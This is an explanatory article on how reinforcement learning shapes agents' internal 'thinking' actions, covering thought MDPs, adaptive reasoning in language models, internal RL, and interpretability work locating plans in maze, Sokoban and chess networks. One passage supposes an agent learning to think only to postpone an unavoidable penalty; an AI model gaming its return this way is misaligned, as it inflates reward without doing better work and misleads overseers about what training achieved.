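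A new internal action can also add little when an existing habit already succeeds. If the mouse has learned to follow the smell of cheese and finds it 88 percent of the time without looking, looking raises its success rate by only 0.02. The average gradient falls to about 0.0002, 25 times smaller than before, in both designs. Participants in the dispute argued from this that simple habits learned early in training could prevent an agent from learning to pursue reward. But this effect lasts only while the habits work. If the mouse moves to mazes where the smell is misleading and its success rate without looking drops to 40 percent, the gradient toward looking returns to 0.00495.

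## When training makes an agent think before it acts

Looking before turning helped the mouse find the cheese, although looking earned no reward. Hanna and Corrado asked when reward training will make an agent think before it acts, given that thinking earns no reward either. Their answer depends mostly on what the agent can do before training starts. Training favors thinking if thinking switches the agent to a better way of acting that its policy already contains.

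### The thought MDP

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states, actions, rewards and discount factor already described, plus the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Hanna and Corrado's thought MDP adds thought states, thought actions, and a rule that gives the next thought state. At each step, the policy receives the environment state s and the thought state τ and picks either an environment action or a thought action.

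An environment action changes only the environment state s and may earn a reward. A thought action changes only the thought state τ and earns no reward. Each action takes one time step, so a thought action delays all later reward by one step.

For each fixed thought state, the agent has an ordinary policy for acting. A mouse with two thought states therefore has two sub-policies, such as heading for the corner and heading for the cheese, and it switches between them by taking a thought action.

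### Why an optimal policy never thinks

Under Hanna and Corrado's assumption that some reward is always within reach, an optimal policy never thinks. A policy that thinks forever earns nothing, so another policy would do better. If a policy instead thinks k times and then acts from thought state τ′, its value is γᵏ · v(s,τ′), where v(s,τ′) is the value of acting from there. A policy that skips those thoughts and immediately takes the same actions earns the same rewards k steps sooner, so its value is v(s,τ′), which is higher.

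With γ at 0.9, two thoughts before a course of action worth 0.8 reduce its value to 0.648. Skipping them restores the full 0.8.

The proof assumes the policy is a table that can pair any situation with any action, so the agent could skip thinking and still take the same action. A real network may be unable to compute the right action in one pass. Hanna and Corrado leave open whether this limit makes thinking more useful, but it is an obvious reason why a language model might keep thinking however long it trains.

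### When an update selects a thought

Policy iteration is an idealized training method that alternates between two steps. The evaluation step calculates the value of every state under the current policy. The improvement step then changes the policy to choose, in each state, the action that would be best if the agent followed the old policy afterward.

Suppose the policy currently takes an environment action in (s,τ), which is worth v(s,τ). A thought that leads to τ′ earns no reward and uses one step, so it is worth γ · v(s,τ′). The improvement step selects the thought only if that beats every environment action, including the current one. Therefore

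v(s,τ) < γ · v(s,τ′) < v(s,τ′).

Whenever policy iteration replaces an action with a thought, the thought leads to a sub-policy that was already better in that situation.

A thought can lead to a better sub-policy and still not be worth the delay. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and thinking leads to a value of 0.8, so thinking is worth 0.72 now. The update selects the thought if the best immediate action is worth 0.60, but keeps the action if it is worth 0.75, even though 0.8 is higher. At this discount, a thought has to raise the value by more than 11 percent to be selected.

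With a discount factor of 0.9 per thought, reaching the sub-policy worth 0.8 after two thoughts is worth 0.648, which is more than the 0.60 from acting immediately. If it takes three thoughts, the value falls to 0.583, and acting immediately is better. When an update selects several thoughts in a row, each leads to a better sub-policy than the last, and thinking stops when the next gain no longer makes up for the delay. The discount plays the role of the cost term in the value of a computation.

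The result also depends on how long a thought takes. Hanna and Corrado discount thoughts and moves equally, but mention that a thought taking 1/k as long as a move could be discounted by γ^(1/k). If thinking takes a tenth as long as moving, a value of 0.8 reached after one thought is worth 0.79, so the update would lead the agent to think first rather than immediately take an action worth 0.75.

### Thinking that appears and then fades

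Hanna and Corrado illustrate the theory with ten squares in a row and a goal at the right end. There are two thought states, τ₀ and τ₁, and γ is 0.9. At the start, the policy always moves left in τ₀ and always moves right in τ₁.

After one iteration, an agent in τ₀ switches to τ₁ and then walks to the goal. After four, it immediately walks right when it is near the goal, but still switches first when farther away. After ten, it walks right from every square without thinking.

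The agent stops thinking first on the squares nearest the goal, then on those farther away. Suppose the step onto the goal earns a reward of 1. Two steps away, once the agent would move directly from the next square, moving right is worth 0.9 and thinking before moving is worth 0.81. Three steps away, if the agent would still think on the next square, moving right is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, the same as thinking now. Moving directly has no advantage until the agent also moves directly from the next square, so the change spreads back from the goal by about one square per iteration.

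Whether an agent thinks before acting can therefore depend on the stage of training. At iteration one, the agent thinks because thinking leads to a better sub-policy. At iteration ten, it no longer thinks, although for several iterations thinking was how it reached the goal.

### Whether a better thought state helps real models

The theory predicts that thinking will emerge only if some thought state leads to higher return. Hanna and Corrado tested this condition on eleven language models with 1,000 addition problems. In one version, the prompt gave five four-digit numbers to add, such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. In the other, the prompt also gave the intermediate steps, which were 8599 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, then 13536 + 6482 + 6850, then 20018 + 6850, so the model had only one addition left to do.

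| Model | Correct without intermediate sums | Correct with them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.9% | 95.2% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Tulu-2-13B | 0.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.9% | 91.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.5% | 85.2% |

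Every model did much better with the intermediate sums. But Hanna and Corrado wrote those sums themselves, and the sums were always correct, so the experiment measures how much a good thought state helps, not how often a model would reach one. A model on its own might never write the intermediate sums, or might get the first one wrong and carry the error into the later ones. Hanna and Corrado also didn't train these models by reward, so they didn't test the prediction that training would strengthen the habit.

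### A small agent that learned when to think

Their other experiment did include reward training. The agent moves around a 5×5 grid and can also output the letters A, B or C, which have no effect on the grid. It earns a reward of 1 only if it visits the bottom-right corner and then the top-left one.

Before reward training, a transformer learned to imitate a demonstrator that kept changing its goal. At each step, the demonstrator drew a new letter with probability 0.25. It headed for the bottom-right corner after drawing A and the top-left corner after drawing B. The transformer reads the whole history, so any letter it outputs affects its later moves. The demonstrations never included the two-corner task, which was labeled C.

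Hanna and Corrado then trained four agents with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. They collected 200 episodes per update and repeated each training run five times. Two agents started from the imitating transformer and two from random weights. In each pair, only one agent could output letters.

The pretrained agent that could output letters learned fastest. The pretrained agent without letters also began to learn, but needed many more updates. The agents that started from random weights learned nothing, with or without letters, because they never found the reward. Thought actions did not help agents that had no sub-policies for them to trigger.

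The successful agent output letters in about 30 percent of its steps at first and about 15 percent at the end. The final rate is close to that of the best episodes, which need two letters in 14 steps. The researchers watched a trained agent output A, walk to the bottom right, output B, and walk to the top left.

Here, the pretrained agent already used the letters often, as the demonstrator had, and reward training made them rarer and better timed. A check on the pretrained models supports this reading. Forcing them to use A at the start and B at the first corner raised their success rate, and when the researchers also blocked letters on all other steps, the models succeeded in almost every episode. The models could already walk to each corner, but they kept changing course.

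The agent without letters learned because moves can influence later actions much as letters do. After two or three moves down, the transformer tends to keep heading for the bottom right. In the formal model, an environment action leaves the thought state unchanged, but in a network that reads its own history, a move can change both the environment state and the thought state.

### What the proofs assume

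Exact policy iteration evaluates every thought in every state, whereas PPO and GRPO learn only from what the agent tries. Hanna and Corrado give a condition for the second case. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in at least 1 percent of runs from its usual thought state and in at least 50 percent from a better one. If it switches to the better state at least 10 percent of the time, its guaranteed success rate rises to 5 percent (10 percent of 50 percent), which improves a known bound on how hard the task is to explore. If it switches only 1 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.5 percent, which is below the original 1 percent, so the bound doesn't improve. The agent may therefore fail to learn a useful thought that it almost never samples, as with the mouse that looked first in one run out of a hundred.

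The proofs also assume that no reward is negative. If the agent faces an unavoidable penalty of 1 and γ is 0.9, acting now is worth −1, acting after ten thoughts is worth −0.35, and thinking forever is worth 0. An agent trained on such a task could learn to think just to delay the penalty, even if its thoughts improve nothing. Someone who sees an agent think more after training should check whether the delay itself increased its return.

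Another assumption is that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. That is reasonable for board games and for writing text, but a self-driving car keeps moving while it thinks. For real-time tasks, Hanna and Corrado suggest a policy that picks an environment action and a thought action at the same time. Thinking then takes no extra step, and the 0.72 threshold no longer applies.

Discounting also affects whether training favors thinking. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, however long the answer is, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 1. The proof that an optimal policy never thinks then fails, because thinking no longer reduces the return by delaying the reward, and a policy that thinks can be as good as one that doesn't. The threshold also disappears, so any improvement in the final answer is enough to favor thinking. If γ were 0.9 per token,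 45 tokens of intermediate sums would cancel the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's entire gain from 0.9 to 95.2 percent.

### Language models trained by reward

Hanna and Corrado describe a language model as a thought MDP by dividing its tokens into two kinds of action. Tokens that can affect the grade are environment actions, and tokens that the grader discards are thought actions. The thought actions together form the thought state. The same word can be either kind of action, depending on where it appears.

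One example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with rewards. It writes its reasoning between two markers, and the program that checks the answer ignores everything between them. Its developers rewarded correct answers, and reasoning that improved the answers became more common.

The match with the theory isn't exact. The theory assumes that a thought action brings no reward, but the developers also rewarded the model for opening and closing a reasoning block properly. The theory can help explain why the reasoning inside the block became useful, but it can't fully explain why the model wrote a block at all.

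In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about the role of the starting policy, although they don't test the thought MDP. Qwen3 models have one mode for reasoning at length and another in which the prompt includes an empty reasoning block that the model can't fill. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO in the second mode only, then tested them on 90 AIME problems.

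The largest model's accuracy rose from 17 to 43 percent. Its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" went from 1.3 to 13 per answer. The original model already scored 74 percent in its reasoning mode, so training closed slightly less than half the gap between the modes.

To test whether the longer answers merely accompanied some new skill, the researchers intervened on the model. They multiplied the change that training had made to the weights by up to three. Accuracy rose to 72 percent but never passed 74, and at the largest multiple about half of the answers contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although no block was open. The original model never wrote that marker in 1,260 answers. In a separate test, the researchers found the few directions in the activations that best separated the two modes and reset the activations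 along those directions to their original values, which removed 75 percent of the gain. That result is for the 8-billion-parameter model only, and the researchers explored the multiples on the same 90 problems they used to score them.

This is close to what the theory describes, because the network already contained a better way of answering and reward moved it in that direction. Zhu and colleagues also found that among answers to the same question, the ones GRPO favored looked more like the reasoning mode than the ones it suppressed. But the shift happened in the weights, and unlike the small grid agent, the model could not choose its official mode with a single action.

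Other researchers let the model choose whether to reason. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), the model starts by writing a control token that turns reasoning on or off. It practices both formats before reward training, so it can already use either one when that training begins. GRPO has no penalty for thinking, so the reward combines correctness with a bonus for brevity. For example, if a model is right 80 percent of the time with reasoning and 60 percent without, rewarding correctness alone favors reasoning. If the lost bonus lowers the value of reasoning by 0.25, that value falls to 0.55, below the 0.60 for answering directly.

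To address the sampling problem, *When2Think* (2026) uses a program that starts half of the training runs with a reasoning block and half with an empty one. Training then provides evidence about both options, even if the model would rarely have tried one of them. After training, the program no longer forces the choice, and the model chooses whether to continue the block or close it.

### Learning when to stop

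The same question arises in agents that don't think in words. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) applies a similar idea to classification. Its agent starts with equal probabilities for all labels and revises them step by step while a recurrent network updates a thought state. The paper describes thought MDPs as close in spirit to its own formulation, which it says was developed independently.

Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained agents to decide how much to compute before each move. The network turns its observation into a vector of 256 numbers and can refine that vector up to eight times with the same block of weights. After each refinement except the eighth, it outputs a probability of stopping. If this probability is 0.3 after the first refinement and 0.5 after the second, the agent has a 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 chance of stopping after the second. PPO adjusts the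 stopping probabilities along with the move probabilities, with a penalty on the expected number of refinements.

In this design, stopping is an internal action because training samples it and credits it with the return, so the agent learns when to think. Refining is not an internal action, because the network has only one way to refine and the agent therefore doesn't select among thoughts.

An agent can save a lot of computation by choosing how many refinements to make in each state. If a fifth of the states need eight refinements and the others need one, an ideal agent averages 2.4 refinements per state (1 + 0.2 × 7). Salla and Stepputtis prove that in such a case any schedule that ignores the state does worse on the same budget.

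The trained agents captured only part of this benefit. Across twelve tasks, they averaged 3.3 refinements. They scored higher than agents using the best fixed number for each task on seven tasks, three of them by a statistically significant margin, tied on one and scored lower on four. On a cube-stacking task with rare misalignments, agents that always refined once scored 0.634 and the adaptive agents scored 0.592. On a task of picking up a cube, the adaptive agents scored 0.493, while a reference that used the simulator's information about difficulty to choose the depth scored 0.676. Agents wouldn't have that information in actual use, but the gap suggests that learning when to think is harder than the theory implies. The time savings were clearer, with the adaptive agents taking 31 to 44 percent less time per decision on four control and robotics tasks than agents that always refined eight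 times.

### Reinforcing controls on another network's activations

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) describe a method they call internal RL, in which the actions that reward training selects are changes to a network's activations.

The experiment began with a base model trained to predict the moves of expert agents walking to colored squares in various orders. The data didn't state the experts' goals, but a probe could decode the current subgoal from the model's activations with some success. The probe did better as a run went on and the expert's moves revealed where it was heading.

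The researchers then froze the base model and added a second network, the metacontroller, which changes the base model's activations at a middle layer. It has three main parts:

- An encoder proposes a code of eight numbers.
- A switching unit outputs a value β between 0 and 1, which sets how far to replace the current code with the proposed one.
- A decoder turns the code into a matrix U, and the program changes the activations from e to e + Ue.

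The metacontroller learned by improving the base model's predictions of the experts' moves. During this stage the encoder had access to the whole run, because an expert's first few steps may fit several destinations. The researchers also penalized codes that deviated too far from a standard normal distribution, so that random codes would later produce sensible behavior. The metacontroller was not given the boundaries between subgoals, but β settled close to 0 or 1 and rose when the expert changed destination.

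The codes had some effect outside the situations they came from. Midway through a run in one test with a simulated four-legged robot, the researchers inserted a code for going to the blue square. The robot reached it 36 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent without the code. For a pair of squares the robot had never visited in that order, a code for the second square raised success from 10 to 24 percent. These effects are modest, though the codes came from noisy random samples.

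For reward training, the researchers replaced the encoder with a policy that receives only past activations. The policy picks a code, the metacontroller applies it until the switching unit signals a change, and then the policy picks another. Only the policy is updated, so the base model is effectively part of its environment.

They tested it on two tasks. In a 7×7 grid with eight colored squares and four walls, the agent had to visit twelve squares in order within 100 steps. The training tasks were half as long and contained the same pairs of squares, but none put the pairs in the order the new task required. In the other task, the four-legged robot had to reach four colored areas in a new order by controlling its eight joints. Both tasks gave a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing for part of it.

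A method similar to GRPO failed when applied directly to the base model's moves, because random sampling completed the task only about once in a million attempts. With codes, the odds can be much better. The grid task consists of six visits to pairs of squares, and there are four pairs. If each code led reliably to one pair, picking six codes at random would succeed once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts, or about 240 times in a million.

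Internal RL reached a high success rate on both tasks, while none of the alternatives learned within a million episodes. One alternative forced the metacontroller to pick a new code at every step. It succeeded fairly often at first but didn't improve, which suggests that better exploration wasn't enough. Picking a new code at every step means crediting the return to as many as 100 choices instead of about six. Another trained the metacontroller and the base model together, and in most cases its switching unit changed code only once, at the start. CompILE, an earlier method for finding subtasks in demonstrations, also failed.

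Kobayashi and colleagues warn that these tasks were controlled and simple, and that the method still needs testing on larger models. The tasks also suited the method well, because each could be solved by reordering routes the base model had already learned. As in Hanna and Corrado's grid, reward training selected among existing skills.

Choosing a code meets all four conditions for an internal action. Deciding when to switch doesn't meet the credit condition, because the switching unit stays frozen during reward training. Choosing a code takes no separate time step, so the agent never has to weigh a better choice against a delay. This makes choosing a code more like choosing an option than like a thought in a thought MDP.

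### Planning a fixed number of steps

*Thinker* (2023) describes an agent that has a learned model of its environment and can take imaginary actions in that model before it takes a real one. Unlike thoughts in a thought MDP, these imaginary actions predict what real actions would lead to. In the model, the mouse could try the left-hand route, see where it leads, return to the junction and try the right-hand route.

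The agent learns whether and how to search. It could learn to try every short sequence of moves, to search more selectively as AlphaZero does, or to ignore the model. The same rewards train its real and imagined actions, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used. Researchers can also display the imagined moves before the agent acts. This is harder when a network plans within its ordinary activations, as some networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban do.

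As Hanna and Corrado point out, the agent takes a fixed number of imaginary steps before each real one, so it learns how to plan but not when. Each imaginary step can count as an internal action, because the agent could have chosen a different one and the return trains that choice. But the agent doesn't choose whether to plan, so starting to plan isn't an internal action. It plans for just as long in an empty corridor as at a difficult junction. One can therefore explain why it imagined the left-hand route first, but it would be false to say that it stopped to think because the choice was hard.

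## Finding the parts of the network that carry the choice

When an agent plans by taking imaginary actions, researchers can read the list of those actions. Most policy networks produce only activations, so researchers have to find out which activations affected a choice and what they represent. They usually start by choosing two actions to contrast, then attribute the difference between the actions' logits to components of the network, probe those components for information, intervene on them, and test the explanation in new situations. Each step can mislead in a different way, so an explanation that rests on only one is weak.

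### Choosing a contrast

To explain why the mouse went right, we have to specify the alternative action. The logit for right is 0.3 higher than the logit for left, and both the corner and cheese components affect that difference. It is 1.5 higher than the logit for staying put, which is 0, and the cheese component does not affect that difference.

Many methods also need two inputs, one on which the network prefers the action and a nearly identical one on which it doesn't. If the inputs differ in many ways, most of the activations will differ too, and comparing them won't show which ones carry the choice. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They made many small random changes to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that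 greatly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker version of the network. Comparing Leela's activations on the original and changed positions then helps locate something that the strong network computes and the weak one doesn't. That might be look-ahead, but it might also be a better rule of thumb.

### Attributing the difference in logits

In the last layer, attribution is simple arithmetic. If hᵢ is the activation of component i and wᵢ(a) is its weight to the logit of action a, then, leaving out any constant terms,

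z(right) − z(left) = Σ hᵢ · (wᵢ(right) − wᵢ(left)), with the sum running over all components i.

For the mouse, this gives +1.5 from the corner component and −1.2 from the cheese component. The formula leaves out any effect that a component in an earlier layer has through later layers. Researchers can measure such a component's total effect by activation patching. They run the network on both inputs, copy the component's activation from one run into the other, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and record how much the logit difference changes.

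Patching one component at a time can miss components that back each other up. Suppose the mouse has two cheese components, each with an output of 1.2, and the left logit equals the larger output. Removing either component leaves the logit at 1.2, so both appear useless, but removing both lowers the probability of left from 0.426 to 0.182. Patching one at a time can also overstate the components' total effect. If the left logit reaches 1.2 only when both are active, removing either one lowers it by the full 1.2, and the two effects add up to 2.4, twice their combined effect.

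### Probing for information

Attribution can locate a component without showing what it represents. To learn what it represents, researchers train a probe, usually a linear one. A linear probe multiplies the activations by a set of weights for each possible answer, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe could have used the lamp component to tell whether the lamp was lit even before the update that gave the component its influence, when its weight to the left logit was zero. A probe may also compute the answer from simpler information, such as the positions of the walls. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw observation and count only the improvement over that baseline as evidence about the network.

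A probe can mix components that the network uses with components that it doesn't. Suppose one channel holds the planned move, and another holds a copy that no later layer uses. A probe might put a weight of 0.6 on the first and 0.8 on the second. If researchers then push the activations one unit along the probe's direction, the first channel moves by only 0.6, so the edit may fail even though the network holds a plan.

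### Intervening and checking elsewhere

Interventions test whether a component affects the action, but they can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. If the corner component's activation always lies between 0.8 and 1.2, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they never received in training. The mouse might then turn left because the network is malfunctioning rather than because it has lost its attraction to the corner. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value from another maze, keeps it in range, although its combination with the surrounding activations may still be unnatural.

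As controls, researchers can make an equally large change in a random direction, or edit the same number of randomly chosen channels. Predicting a particular new action is also better than predicting only that the action will change, because damage to the network could easily stop the mouse from reaching the cheese but is unlikely to send it into a dead end that the researchers picked beforehand.

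Finally, an explanation worked out on one set of mazes may fit only those mazes. It should also predict what happens in larger mazes, in mazes with a different layout, and preferably in networks trained from other random initial weights.

### The cheese channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) applied much of this procedure to one of the maze agents trained by Langosco and colleagues. The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters, and during training the cheese was always in the 5×5 region at the top right of the maze. The contrast was between heading for the cheese and heading for the corner at a "decision square", where the two routes separate.

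The first step was to study the agent's behavior in 5,239 mazes with a decision square, where it reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. Three distances predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The shorter each distance was, the more likely the agent was to go to the cheese.

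The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is a surprising factor, since an agent trying to reach the cheese quickly would need only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit, but the evidence is thin. Leaving this distance out lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 percent, and the distance had the expected effect in only nine of the 13 networks they compared, which were trained with cheese regions of different sizes.

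About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations laid out roughly like the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They tested the 11 channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the replacement changed that action in 11 percent. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

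In a stricter control, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Replacing the 11 channels changed the probabilities by 1.26 percent when the cheese location was random and by 0.88 percent when it was the same. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. The cheese channels affected the probabilities more than the random ones did, and only they responded to where the cheese was, but most of their effect remained even when the cheese hadn't moved.

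In the best-known experiment, the researchers changed just one of 32,768 activations. They set a point in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the path to the top-right corner, so it competed with the agent's tendency to head for that corner instead of replacing it.

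To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each square. In 13×13 mazes this averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with an edit to all 11 channels. At a steady per-step probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step path without deviating 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent at 0.695. It can still arrive after a pause or a wrong step, which the measure doesn't count. Moving real cheese to the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

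They also built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to head for the cheese in a set of 100 mazes. This seems to work mostly by removing the information that there is cheese at a particular spot. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same result as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. Adding the vector had no effect, so it probably doesn't represent how much the agent wants cheese.

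A similar vector for the corner showed the reverse pattern. Adding it drew the agent toward the top right, but to the researchers' surprise, subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. When they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both effects appeared. These results fit an agent with at least two learned tendencies whose strength depends on the maze, much like the mouse at its junction. Mini and colleagues didn't look for planned routes in the activations, so they can't rule them out, but their results can be explained without the agent comparing where its two routes lead.

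### Probing a Sokoban agent for plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) network solves these puzzles well, and solves more of them when it gets extra time before moving. It learns without a model of the game. It has three recurrent layers and updates them three times before each move, in steps called ticks.

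Doing better with extra time suggests planning but doesn't prove it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for saying that an agent plans. The agent has to form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result.

They trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never." Each layer has 32 activations per square, so a probe with five possible answers needs only 160 weights, too few to compute much by itself. The probes did far better than probes of the same kind trained on the raw board. Adding the neighboring squares' activations made little difference, so the network represents each part of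 the plan in the activations for the square it concerns.

Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows, which usually connect boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these maps change from tick to tick. In some levels, the arrows first marked an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one. In others, they led a box first to one target and then to another. Several lines of arrows grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. This resembles bidirectional search, which saves time because the two ends meet in the middle. If each end grows by one square per round, a route of 12 squares takes 6 rounds instead of 12.

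These were selected examples, so the researchers also measured the process over 1,000 episodes. They made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes predicted its later moves better as the ticks went by. This is consistent with a plan that improves over time, but the agent could also have been settling on a choice without improving it.

The interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally chose the short one. The routes were for the agent itself in 200 levels and for a box in another 200. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level using the long route. As a control,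 they used random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors, used as a control, sent the agent the long way in about 30 percent of levels, and the rate varied greatly from one set to the next. Some of the apparent success of any such edit may therefore come from simply disturbing the network. But the probe vectors did much better at every layer.

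The probe's arrow on the edited square can't confirm that the edit changed the plan. The probe scores an answer as w · g, where w is its weights for that answer and g is the activations, so adding w to g always raises the score by w · w. That arrow would tend to change even if the network ignored the edit. The relevant evidence is the agent's behavior and the arrows on squares the researchers didn't edit. In the examples they give, those arrows also shifted to the new route.

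They then looked at when planning appeared in training. Over the first 50 million steps, the saved versions of the agent with more accurate probes also solved more additional levels when given time to think. Many things improve together during training, so this correlation alone would be weak evidence, but it agrees with the interventions.

### Reading the plan without a probe

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a DRC network had a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead, and that the agent walked in circles at the start of levels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how such a network builds its plan.

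The network's three layers have 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected all of them and labeled 59 as path channels, most of which represent one direction of movement. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box right from that square at some point. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the agent can plan to push one box right across a square and another box down across the same square later.

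To test the labels, they erased each channel's memory of the previous step and let the network recompute the channel from the current observation. This kept the activations closer to their usual range than holding them at zero would have. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. Part of that gap could come from the larger number of path channels, so they also erased 37 path channels picked at random, which lowered the share by 41.3 percent.

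They also edited activations to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take.

| What the researchers edited | Agent took the intended action |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action across the grid | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Direction from a box probe | 82.5% |
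| Direction from an agent probe | 20.7% |

The channels in the first two rows have the highest scores but provide the least evidence about planning. They pass the next action to the output, so editing them is almost the same as editing the logits. The agent path channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included steps when it was pushing one.

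Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Their conclusion is convincing for the agent's own movement, where the probe scored 20.7 percent and the channels scored 53.2 percent. For boxes, the probe scored 82.5 percent and the channels 86.3 percent, with overlapping margins of error, so the probe may have found nearly the same representation as the one in the channels.

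The network extends its plan using kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Where the "box right" channel is active, one kernel adds activity to the same channel one square further right, which extends a path forward from a box. Another adds activity one square to the left, which extends a path backward from a target. Kernels that connect channels for different directions let the path turn, but they are weaker, so paths tend to continue straight until something blocks them.

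Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop a path from growing into them. The same kernels carry the negative values back along the path and erase it, so another path can replace it. In one level, a path growing back from the target went straight up at a fork, turned right and hit a wall. The negative values traveled back and weakened the choice to go straight at the fork, and a path that turned there replaced it. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the plan ran through the wall. Across 512 levels, forcing a negative value to be positive protected the neighboring part of the plan in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 percent for short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

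When two paths lead away from the same square, the channels for their directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels responsible for this, both paths stayed active.

The network chooses the path that connects first and with more activity, rather than comparing lengths. Short paths normally connect first, so the agent usually pushes a box along the shortest route. Because each step in training also reduced its reward by 0.1, comparing lengths would be a natural explanation of its choices. Knowing the mechanism, the researchers could test that explanation by starting the network with two half-built paths, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each with two squares left to complete. The agent chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

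The account also held up outside the training levels, which were all 10×10. The agent failed on zigzag levels larger than 15×15 because activity faded along the path. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 prevented this fading, and the agent then solved zigzags up to 25×25. Larger multipliers could leave the plan stuck in a loop while other activations changed chaotically. Four networks trained from different random initial weights developed similar channels and kernels. But 21 of the 96 channels have no label. The researchers also can't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan.

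### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela normally combines its network with a search, but Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, and looked for signs that Leela's network represents the player's second move from the current position, which they call the third move because the opponent moves in between.

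They measured effects in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the square where the third move lands, at layer 10, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 13, or from 90 to 58. The largest effect in each puzzle among the squares with no obvious role averaged only 0.55. They also found an attention head (a part of the network that copies information between squares) that often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Cutting that one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with 92 percent accuracy.

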